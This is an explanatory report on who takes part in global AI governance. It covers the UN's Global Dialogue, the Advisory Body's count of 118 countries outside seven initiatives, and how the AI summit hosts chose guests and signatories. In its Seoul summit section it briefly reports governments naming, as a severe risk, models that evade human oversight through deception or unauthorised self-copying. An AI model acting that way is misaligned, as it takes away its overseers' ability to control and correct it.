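# Who is represented in global AI governance: the United Nations dialogue and the AI summits

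## How international forums on AI arose, and what a mandate is

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards, institutions and regular meetings through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence (AI), which a few companies build and much of the world uses. Governments first agreed on common principles for AI in 2019 and met for the first summit on AI safety in 2023. In July 2026 the United Nations (UN) held the first session of a standing forum on AI governance that all 193 of its member states may attend.

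For most of those years, most countries belonged to none of the main groups. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who was the Advisory Body's principal researcher when it drafted that report, describes international responses to AI in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) as fragmented, unevenly representative and "overwhelmingly non-binding". A country's absence presumably matters less when a meeting is only for discussion than when it produces law, though early discussions can shape later law.

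### What a forum can produce

At a minimum, a forum lets governments exchange views. This is the main purpose of the UN's new meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments discuss cooperation and compare practices, and the two chairs then write a summary on their own authority. States don't negotiate the summary, so it doesn't commit them to anything. When the Advisory Body proposed such a meeting, it said that regular exchange could make national rules more compatible and that states could volunteer information about AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies.

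A declaration goes further, because governments agree on the wording. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) "resolve" to cooperate on AI risks and "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to control dangerous capabilities. These verbs express intentions, and the text has no ratification procedure or penalty. A government that ignores such a declaration may damage its reputation, but it doesn't break any law. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

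Forums can also set technical and policy standards. Technical standards specify how engineers should build, measure or document a system. They come from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and the International Organization for Standardization. By the Advisory Body's count, the number of technical standards related to AI rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but the bodies concerned had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so the count is a poor measure of how much they had settled. Policy standards set goals for governments. The main one on AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy.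 Neither kind of standard is binding by itself, but a legislature can make one binding by writing it into national law. The OECD concluded in 2024 that its text had become a significant reference for national policymaking, which seems plausible, although the OECD was assessing its own work.

Only a treaty binds states directly, and it binds only those that accept it. The example on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. Signing signals intent, but signatories take on the obligations only when they ratify. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to *Framework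 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. By the end of June 2026, only the EU, which is not a Council member state, had ratified it, according to the change log of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. The convention was therefore not yet in force.

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly is the UN body in which every member state has a seat and one vote. Designated important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, require a two-thirds majority, and other questions require a simple majority, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. In practice, states usually negotiate a text until nobody wants a vote, and the Assembly then adopts it by consensus. About 80% of resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations'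 *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, but any single state can force a vote by requesting one.

Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a state can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass without a vote. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 this way, creating the Global Dialogue and a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States could have asked for a vote but chose not to. At the same meeting it did ask for one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 it demanded a vote on the appointment of the Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Its representative called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach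 of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The consensus of August 2025 is therefore evidence that no state objected strongly enough to force a vote, but not that 193 governments wanted the forum.

With few exceptions, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The exceptions that The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists concern the running of the UN itself: approving the regular budget, electing members of certain UN councils, and admitting, suspending or expelling member states. An Assembly resolution on AI therefore cannot oblige a country to regulate an AI company.

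### What a mandate is

Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they can create UN bodies because the Assembly has authority over the UN's own organization. Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, it may set up the subsidiary bodies it needs, and it can also instruct the UN's staff, the Secretariat. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, defines a mandate as a request or directive for action by the Secretariat or another implementing body that member states set out in the Charter or in a resolution or decision. Only the member states can decide when to create, change or end mandates, and the Secretariat carries them out.

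A forum's mandate is a decision, made by a body with the authority to make it, that creates the forum and sets its tasks, membership and duration. Resolution 79/325, titled in part *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), does all of this. It gives the Dialogue a list of subjects, all civilian, opens it to governments and other interested parties, schedules it every year, and leaves whether it continues to a review at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The resolution requires the Secretariat to support the meeting but does not require states to attend.

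A mandate does not guarantee money. In 2024, more than 15% of Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", according to the Secretary-General's review, which describes the practice as unsustainable. The AI resolution contains the same phrase.

The summit at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, began instead with a decision by one government. On 7 June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers". No international body had asked for the meeting or voted on it, and none needed to, because any government may invite guests. The British government also decided which countries were key. A week before the summit Sunak (2023), in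 *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that he had invited China, acknowledged that some people would have left it out, and argued that no serious strategy could ignore a leading AI power. Inviting China may well have been a good decision, but one government still made the choice for everyone else, and a country without an invitation had no rule to appeal to.

The two methods also differ in speed. The British government held its summit 21 weeks after announcing it, and did not have to agree terms with anyone first. In September 2024, UN member states decided in principle to hold a Global Dialogue. They first met in it more than 21 months later, having spent about half that time agreeing the terms.

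The countries at Bletchley wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but gave nobody the job of organising the meeting. The summits continued because other governments offered to host them, and each new host could change the subject. Chesterman notes that by the 2025 summit in Paris, "AI Safety" had given way to "AI Action", and many attendees thought the event was closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI. The chairs of the Global Dialogue also pick its main topics, but they must choose within a list of tasks that the Assembly has fixed.

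### Universal, plurilateral, multistakeholder

The Global Dialogue is a universal forum, meaning that all 193 UN member states have the right to take part. But delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Bletchley summit was plurilateral, meaning that only some states took part. The word comes mostly from trade law. Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse (2025), in *Plurilateralism*, give the standard legal meaning as an agreement among more than two parties that lacks the wide membership of a multilateral treaty. They prefer a narrower definition, which covers only binding agreements among some members of a larger organisation and excludes informal coalitions. The AI summits would not count under that definition. Writers on AI governance usually use the broader sense, which covers groups that choose their members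 in different ways. A summit host sends invitations, while the OECD has membership rules but also lets non-members adhere to its AI principles.

A forum is multistakeholder if companies, researchers and civil society organisations take part alongside governments, however many countries are represented. The Bletchley summit was multistakeholder by invitation. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists AI companies, civil society groups and research experts among the participants. The Global Dialogue is also multistakeholder, and so was the Advisory Body. The Body's 39 members came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan or Brazilian expert on such a body would not give Kenya or Brazil a say. Taking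 part in a forum also does not guarantee a role in its decisions. Companies took part in the Bletchley summit, but only governments and the EU are parties to the Bletchley Declaration.

### From the OECD principles to the Global Dialogue

The first agreement among governments on AI came from the OECD, a body with limited membership. Its 36 members adopted AI principles on 22 May 2019, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from them. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

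The summits and the UN process started within a week of each other in 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the Advisory Body on 26 October, the same day Sunak gave his speech about the guest list. The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one in March on safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development and one in July on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Neither created a forum on AI governance. In September the Advisory Body's final report recommended a policy dialogue twice a year. On 22 September member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they decided to start a Global Dialogue and a Scientific Panel. Costa Rica and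 Spain then led several months of negotiations over the details. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces these negotiations draft by draft. The General Assembly adopted the terms of reference in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Until the resolution of August 2025, no standing UN forum had the task of discussing AI governance. The UN had addressed AI in the UNESCO recommendation and the two resolutions of 2024, and many of its agencies dealt with some part of the subject. But the Advisory Body found that each agency worked within its own specific mandate and that none covered AI governance as a whole. The 2025 resolution closed the formal part of this gap by giving every member state the right to attend one meeting a year,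 of up to two days. It did not give any of them a seat at the OECD or an invitation to the next summit. Chesterman points out that many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, such as what to build and when to release it, remain with a small number of private companies.

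## How the Advisory Body counted the countries left out

In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence compared seven AI initiatives and found that seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. The figure of 118 is now the usual shorthand for how few countries take part in AI governance. It comes from a single diagram and depends on choices about what to count. The Advisory Body disclosed the main choices in notes that later writers mostly left out.

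The UN picked the Body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations and convened them for twelve months, according to the Body's web page. They consulted over 2,000 people in five months, then produced the final report in less than three months. The report reflects a "majority consensus", so no member had to endorse every point in it.

### The seven initiatives and the seven countries

The sample consists of texts and negotiations among governments, all outside the UN and all spanning more than one region:

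- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a group of governments that cooperates on responsible AI and now works jointly with the OECD
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
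- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024)

Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven texts. These are the G7 members, and no other country could have been party to all seven because one is a G7 statement. A country outside the G7 could be party to six at most, and a country outside both the G7 and the G20 to five. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, redrew the diagram in *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) and concluded that G7 members largely drive the seven initiatives. They probably do, but the choice of which initiatives to count guaranteed part of that result.

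The initiatives also overlap. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, and the Seoul text followed up on Bletchley. A country without close ties to the OECD was therefore likely to miss several at once, so a score of zero is weaker evidence of exclusion than seven independent omissions would be.

The G7 countries were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 countries were party to none. Of the 68 countries in between, two were party to six initiatives, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. This means that 44 of the 75 countries that were party to any initiative were party to only one or two. If each country scores one point for every initiative it was party to, the total for all UN members is 211 out of a possible 1,351, and the G7 countries account for 49 of those points.

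The Advisory Body broke down the 118 by the five regional groups that the UN uses for elections:

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and Others (includes the US, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 | 0% |

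The diagram names only the top seven countries, but membership lists supply many of the other names. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists eight Latin American countries as OECD members or adherents to its AI principles: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Latin America and the Caribbean had exactly eight countries above zero, so no Caribbean country was among them. The six African countries appear to be Egypt, which adheres to the OECD principles; South Africa, which is in the G20; Senegal, which joined the Global Partnership; and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley.

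### The counting rule

The Advisory Body treated a country as party to an initiative if its government had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself. Portugal, for example, got no credit for the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed but Portugal did not. This rule lowered the scores of many EU countries but did not affect the 118, because every EU country belongs to the Council of Europe and so had a place in the convention's drafting group. The rule matters much more for the seven at the top, because many more countries would have scored close to seven if the EU's signature had counted for all its members.

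The drafting group doesn't fit the rule well, because the convention opened for signature only in September 2024, the month the report came out. With no signatures to count, the Advisory Body counted participation in the negotiations instead. The included countries therefore had Andorra and San Marino among them, although neither belongs to the OECD or the G20 and neither signed anything at the summits. Because the drafting group was a European organisation's, it contained nearly all of Europe, which partly explains the bottom two rows of the table.

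Only eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI convention. Five were Latin American and none was African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez et al., 2026). Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was finished.

### Being party to a text is not influence over it

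A country that accepted an invitation to Bletchley Park, sent a minister and added its name to a declaration written by other governments' officials would score one out of seven. A country that spent two years negotiating the Council of Europe convention, and also helped write a UNESCO recommendation and a General Assembly resolution on AI, would score one as well, because only the convention is in the sample. If it had worked only on the UN texts, it would have scored zero. The first country could raise its score to two by adhering to the OECD principles, without having helped draft any of these texts.

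At the UN, states form informal "groups of friends" to promote a subject. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Morocco and the United States have hosted one on AI for sustainable development since June 2024, and Zambia and China started one on AI capacity-building that December. Morocco and Zambia both seem to be among the 118.

Okolo and Raji object to this kind of inclusion on principle. They argue that developing countries need a significant role in originating agreements, and that an invitation to sign a finished one doesn't give them that role. By that standard, even the count of 75 overstates how many countries are included.

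*Politics, Technology, and Trade* (2025), a blog analysis, attempts to measure effort by scoring all 193 states on two General Assembly resolutions, the March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a later one on military AI. A state gets 1 for presenting the draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 otherwise. No state presented both drafts. This method comes closer to measuring influence than counting signatures does, although a co-sponsor may have contributed little more than its name.

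### What the sample leaves out

The Advisory Body excluded three texts, listed in a footnote: UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, 78/265 on safe and trustworthy systems and 78/311 on capacity-building.

A country is among the 118 in the "none" group only if it is absent from every text in the sample, so adding a text can lower the number but never raise it. Another G7 statement would not change it, while a universal text would bring it to or near zero. UNESCO's Recommendation would do this alone, because it applies to all 194 of UNESCO's member states, as ITU notes, and those include nearly every UN member. Adding a text can also shrink, but never enlarge, the group of countries that are party to every text. Both headline numbers therefore depend on how many texts the Body chose and on which ones.

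The omitted texts were well known. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI*, from a British research service on development, calls UNESCO "unquestionably the most influential actor" in non-binding AI governance, partly because so many states have adopted its text. More than 120 countries co-sponsored resolution 78/265, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*. Only 75 countries scored above zero in the Advisory Body's count, so at least 45 of the co-sponsors must have been among the 118 that scored zero. Those countries had publicly backed an international text on AI six months before the report listed them as party to nothing in its sample.

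The sample also leaves out regional agreements. By the time the report appeared, the African Union had endorsed a continental AI strategy, Southeast Asian countries had issued a joint guide on AI governance, and Latin American and Caribbean governments had produced in Santiago a declaration on AI ethics.

Leaving out the universal texts is still defensible, because the Advisory Body wanted to examine who was missing from the smaller groups, and a text that covers every country can't show that. But it was a UN body arguing for a UN forum, and the choice produced the most striking number available. The count shows only that, in 2024, 118 countries had not joined any of seven leading interregional agreements or negotiations between governments outside the UN, which is narrower than the usual claim.

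### Three gaps, and why exclusion matters

The Advisory Body used the count as evidence of what it called a representation gap, one of three gaps in international AI governance. Besides the missing signatures, the Body worried that national and regional scientific assessments of AI leave out much of the world, which affects which questions researchers ask and how they fund and carry out the work. Another of the three, the coordination gap, is the risk that separate initiatives, including those of the UN's own agencies, will split the world into incompatible sets of rules.

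The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. The Body pointed to weak accountability and a lack of money. It found no global fund able to pay for the AI capacity that poorer countries need, and estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That was less than 1% of private AI investment in 2023. One existing UN fund had started a digital transformation programme in 2023 and had financed only one project through it, for $250,000. Attending every summit would do little to close this gap, because a fully represented country can still lack computing power and trained regulators.

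One of the Body's main objections to exclusion was that it is unfair. AI affects people everywhere, so more of them should have a meaningful role in deciding how to govern it. It thought that exclusion had already shaped agendas, and listed some regions' priorities that major initiatives neglect, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. UNCTAD adds that many developing countries supply AI companies with rare-earth metals and content moderators, yet have little say over the rules.

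The other reason is that partial governance may not work. AI systems cross borders, so an incident can involve several jurisdictions, and a country outside the rules can undercut those inside them. The Advisory Body argued that any future red line, perhaps comparable to the ban on human cloning, could be enforced only with worldwide support. It also thought that governments that disagree anticipate more threats together than like-minded ones do. It accepted that small groups make sense while countries are still experimenting, but expected representation to matter more as governance matured. Several of the sampled initiatives let new countries join, but the Body doubted that this would widen participation fast enough.

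The count of 118 countries is better evidence for the argument about fairness than for the one about effectiveness. Preventing a race to the bottom on safety first requires agreement among the countries where companies build the most capable systems, and those countries were not among the 118. China belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which apparently gave it a score of two, the same as Kenya's. For the risk of an arms race, China's score of two is more worrying than most of the scores of zero. The 118 countries matter more for responding to incidents, because people use these systems almost everywhere.

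### How the number travelled

UNCTAD repeated the claim carefully in its 2025 report, which listed the seven initiatives, said that 118 countries were party to none, and described the UN's texts in a separate section. The publicity was less careful. A page on UNCTAD's website describes the 118 countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions", and UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), a news story about the same report, describes them as missing from such discussions altogether. That was untrue even in 2024, since almost all of them had taken part in adopting the UNESCO Recommendation or could have spoken on the Assembly's resolutions.

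Other sources cite the count without mentioning the sample it was based on. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) states that 118 countries "are not party to any significant international AI governance initiative". The article used the present tense thirteen months after the count, and the word "significant" implies that the UN's own texts are not significant. By 2026, the count was also being attributed to the wrong source. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* credits it to UNCTAD instead of the Advisory Body. It also calls the count "the most quotable expression of the gap", and that description is probably right.

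Academic writers have read more into the report than a tally of signatures can support. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws from it the paradox that governments have created many frameworks but only a few states participate "actively and continuously" in the most significant ones. That may well be true, but it can't be established from the count, because a government that signs once and never returns gets the same point as one that attends every working group.

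People who accept the number can still disagree about what to do about it. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and today's diverse, decentralised efforts beneficial. On that view, a country's absence from one group may be harmless if it can join others.

The Advisory Body correctly expected its analysis to be out of date "within months". Later summits produced new lists of signatories, and every UN member may now attend the Global Dialogue. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed. Ten of them were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Only six African countries had scored above zero in the Advisory Body's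 2024 count, so at least four of the ten were among the 118 countries left out.

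## How summit hosts choose participants, and which countries signed

The Advisory Body's sample included the main texts of the first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The summits in Paris and New Delhi produced two more texts, with much longer lists of signatories. Of the 118 countries that the Body had counted as party to none of the texts in its sample, about 31 have since signed at least one of the two newer ones. Signing gave these countries no right to attend the next summit. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and seems to finish the text before most of the guests arrive.

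### From an offer to host to a signed text

Governments volunteer to host the summits; there was no election, and no body existed that could have held one. The British government put itself forward in 2023, and the next hosts were settled at its summit. South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months, and France would then hold one in person, as Chambers (2023) reported.

Switzerland's route to hosting is easier to follow. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department covers communications, attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and in Paris he expressed interest in hosting one, according to a June 2025 release from the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government. Swiss officials then prepared the bid with India, the next host. By January 2026 they had secured the money. The final decision was to be made at the summit in New Delhi, according to the Swiss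 Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). On 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told the leaders and ministers there that Switzerland was ready. He also said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which would host in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported. The leaders and ministers in New Delhi probably had little left to decide, since the funding was in place and the 2028 host was already lined up.

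Successive hosts share the work. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit and India co-chaired the Paris one, so each helped run two meetings. Few governments can compete for that advantage, and all the hosts so far, as well as both announced ones, are rich or very large countries.

The host also draws up the guest list. The British list, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included 27 other governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven international bodies. The academic and civil society group seems to have included only one African organisation, the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, and only one from Latin America, the National University of Cordoba.

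By 7 September 2023, Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 member states, according to UKTN (2023), a technology news site: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They were also the only EU members to endorse the declaration in November. UKTN expected South Africa to attend too, but it is on neither the guest list nor the declaration. Only three of Africa's 54 countries took part. A minister later said, in a statement recorded by the UK Parliament, that the 28 governments represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This is correct, largely because a few of the 28 countries are very large.

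The organisers of the ministers' session in Seoul used participation in an existing project as their criterion. They expected 30 countries, the EU and the UN, all of which were participating in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This is more orderly than picking "key countries", but it makes attendance depend on who had joined the report.

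The summit series had an inner circle of governments from the beginning. On the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders from ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with the heads of ten AI companies and issued a statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, India and Kenya had endorsed the main declaration the day before but were not part of this group. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

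The host also sets the agenda. Before the first summit, the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the subject to risks from the most recent advances in AI, which it called frontier AI. A government more concerned with access to computing power could raise the matter at Bletchley Park, but it was outside the summit's subject. As chair, the UK Government also wrote the account of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), much as the Global Dialogue's chairs do.

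Governments settle most of a summit's declaration before they meet. The UK Government (2023) announced the Bletchley agreement on the first morning or soon after, while its technology secretary was still opening the summit. For the Paris summit, all EU member states had voted to endorse the text by 7:09 p.m. on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2025). The next day EU officials circulated the version for adoption, mentioning only one change, a minor update to the title (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

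Before the Paris summit, a separate working group on AI governance met for seven months, chaired by Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French one. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. This gave 17 companies and civil society groups a place in the preparations. But the resulting statement was issued by the two chairs and is not the declaration that governments signed. It is unclear how much of the statement went into the declaration.

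Signing such a declaration creates no legal obligation. The EU, for example, classified the Paris text as a non-binding instrument. Countries also have no firm deadline for signing. New Zealand was on the British guest list in 2023 but did not join the Bletchley Declaration until the following October, while Chile endorsed the declaration without being on the published guest list. After the New Delhi summit, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed within days of each other, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A list of signatories is therefore a poor record of who attended.

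### The record of four summits

The hosts published different kinds of lists. Britain listed both guests and signatories. For Seoul, the British programme gives the expected number of countries, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both agreed texts with the countries' names. The French list is in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the Indian list is from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). These last two lists are of signatories, so they don't show how many governments attended.

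| Summit | Main subject | Governments invited or present | Governments that endorsed the text | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 on the guest list, including the UK | 28 and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None known |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Not listed separately | 10 and the EU | None known; China, India and Kenya were not party |
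| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | The same, with thresholds for severe risks | 30 expected, with the EU and the UN | 27 and the EU | China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, work, energy and access | Participants of all kinds from over 100 countries | 57 on the first list, including the Vatican, and the European Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and adoption | Not listed | 90 and the EU | None known |

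Sources differ on how many countries signed the Paris declaration. The Élysée's first list numbers its countries from 1 to 58 but includes Estonia twice, and newspapers reported 58 countries. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and some evidently did. Climate Action later counted 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, including the Vatican.

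The first list also has 15 signatories that are not countries, including the UN, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the university Sciences Po, and the company Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. At the other summits, only governments and intergovernmental organisations are party to the main text. Besides the 90 countries, New Delhi's list has only the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

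Most of the increase from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to 57 in Paris came from the EU. All 27 EU members signed in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley Park, so they account for 21 of the 29 additional countries. The number of African signatories rose from three to seven. The further increase to 90 at New Delhi came from outside the EU, since all its members had already signed in Paris. Twelve African countries signed at New Delhi, as did much of South and Central Asia. Neither South Africa nor Nigeria is on the New Delhi list, although Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts.

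A country may be missing from a list of signatories because its government refused, was not invited, or did not answer in time. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. That would account for the gap between the 30 countries expected and the 27 that signed, but there is a public record of attendance only for China. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed at the first two summits but are absent from the first Paris list. Their absence drew none of the attention that the American and British absences did. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia signed again in New Delhi.

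### Six countries through the series

India and Kenya endorsed a text at every summit, though neither belonged to the smaller group that issued the Seoul leaders' declaration. India's position improved the most. It was a guest at Bletchley Park, a signatory of the ministers' text in Seoul, co-chair in Paris and host in New Delhi. In Paris, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, used his role as co-chair to argue against leaving the Global South behind, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Kenya's role changed less, but in Paris it became one of nine founding members of a platform to fund and support public-interest AI projects. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries on the lists of all four summits.

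China endorsed the texts of the Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi summits. It also sent officials, researchers and leading companies to Seoul and took part in the safety discussions there, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The press release doesn't list China among the signatories of the Seoul statement or explain why. China may not have signed because the statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration on thresholds and safety testing, but this is a guess. A general objection to the summits would not explain it, since China endorsed texts both before and after Seoul.

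The United States signed at Bletchley Park and signed both texts in Seoul. It didn't sign in Paris and gave no immediate explanation, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. Vice President J.D. Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" at the summit, which made the general direction of the American objection clear enough, though not the specific objection to the Paris text. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

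Britain also declined to sign in Paris, which is odder because it had started the summit series. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters there that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". That reason could be given for declining almost any initiative. The spokesperson also said that discussions were continuing and that Britain was joining other initiatives.

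Nobody has said why both governments found the New Delhi text acceptable, but the wording offers some clues. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, and they wanted AI to be trustworthy "taking into account international frameworks for all". The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the UN nor its new bodies, although the General Assembly had created them six months earlier. It refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty" and to "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States forced a vote against the Scientific Panel's members in the same month as the declaration, so it would presumably have resisted a text praising the Panel.

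Seychelles, an island state of little more than 100,000 people, was not on the British guest list in 2023 and did not sign in Seoul or Paris. It first appeared in the series as number 73 on the New Delhi list. Its signature carries as much formal weight as China's, but it took no part while the inner circle was setting up AI safety institutes and discussing tests with companies.

### From safety to action to impact

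The Bletchley Declaration contains the word "risk" more than a dozen times. The Paris statement uses it once, about the integrity of information. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety".

Seoul produced the most specific commitments of the series, so the change was not a steady decline. On 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, among other places, so at least one Chinese company signed a summit text in Seoul, although the Chinese government did not. Companies that had not already published a framework for measuring the risks of their frontier models were to do so before the Paris summit. They would also set thresholds at which they would consider risks unmanageable, with input from governments and AI safety institutes, according to the UK Government. Michelle Donelan, then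 the British technology secretary, described these as levels of risk beyond which the companies would not release a model.

The next day, 27 governments and the EU addressed the same problem. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

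The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the proposals. Its only reference to the companies' promises is aLine in which the signatories commend the first two summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi one sets up any check on whether the 16 companies kept their promises, and the official record of the series doesn't distinguish a company that published a serious framework from one that published nothing.

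Most of the Paris text concerns other subjects. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs, and wanted to avoid concentration in the AI market. The main theme of the New Delhi summit was access to AI. India, the host, arranged the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". The signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and noted a charter on spreading access to them.

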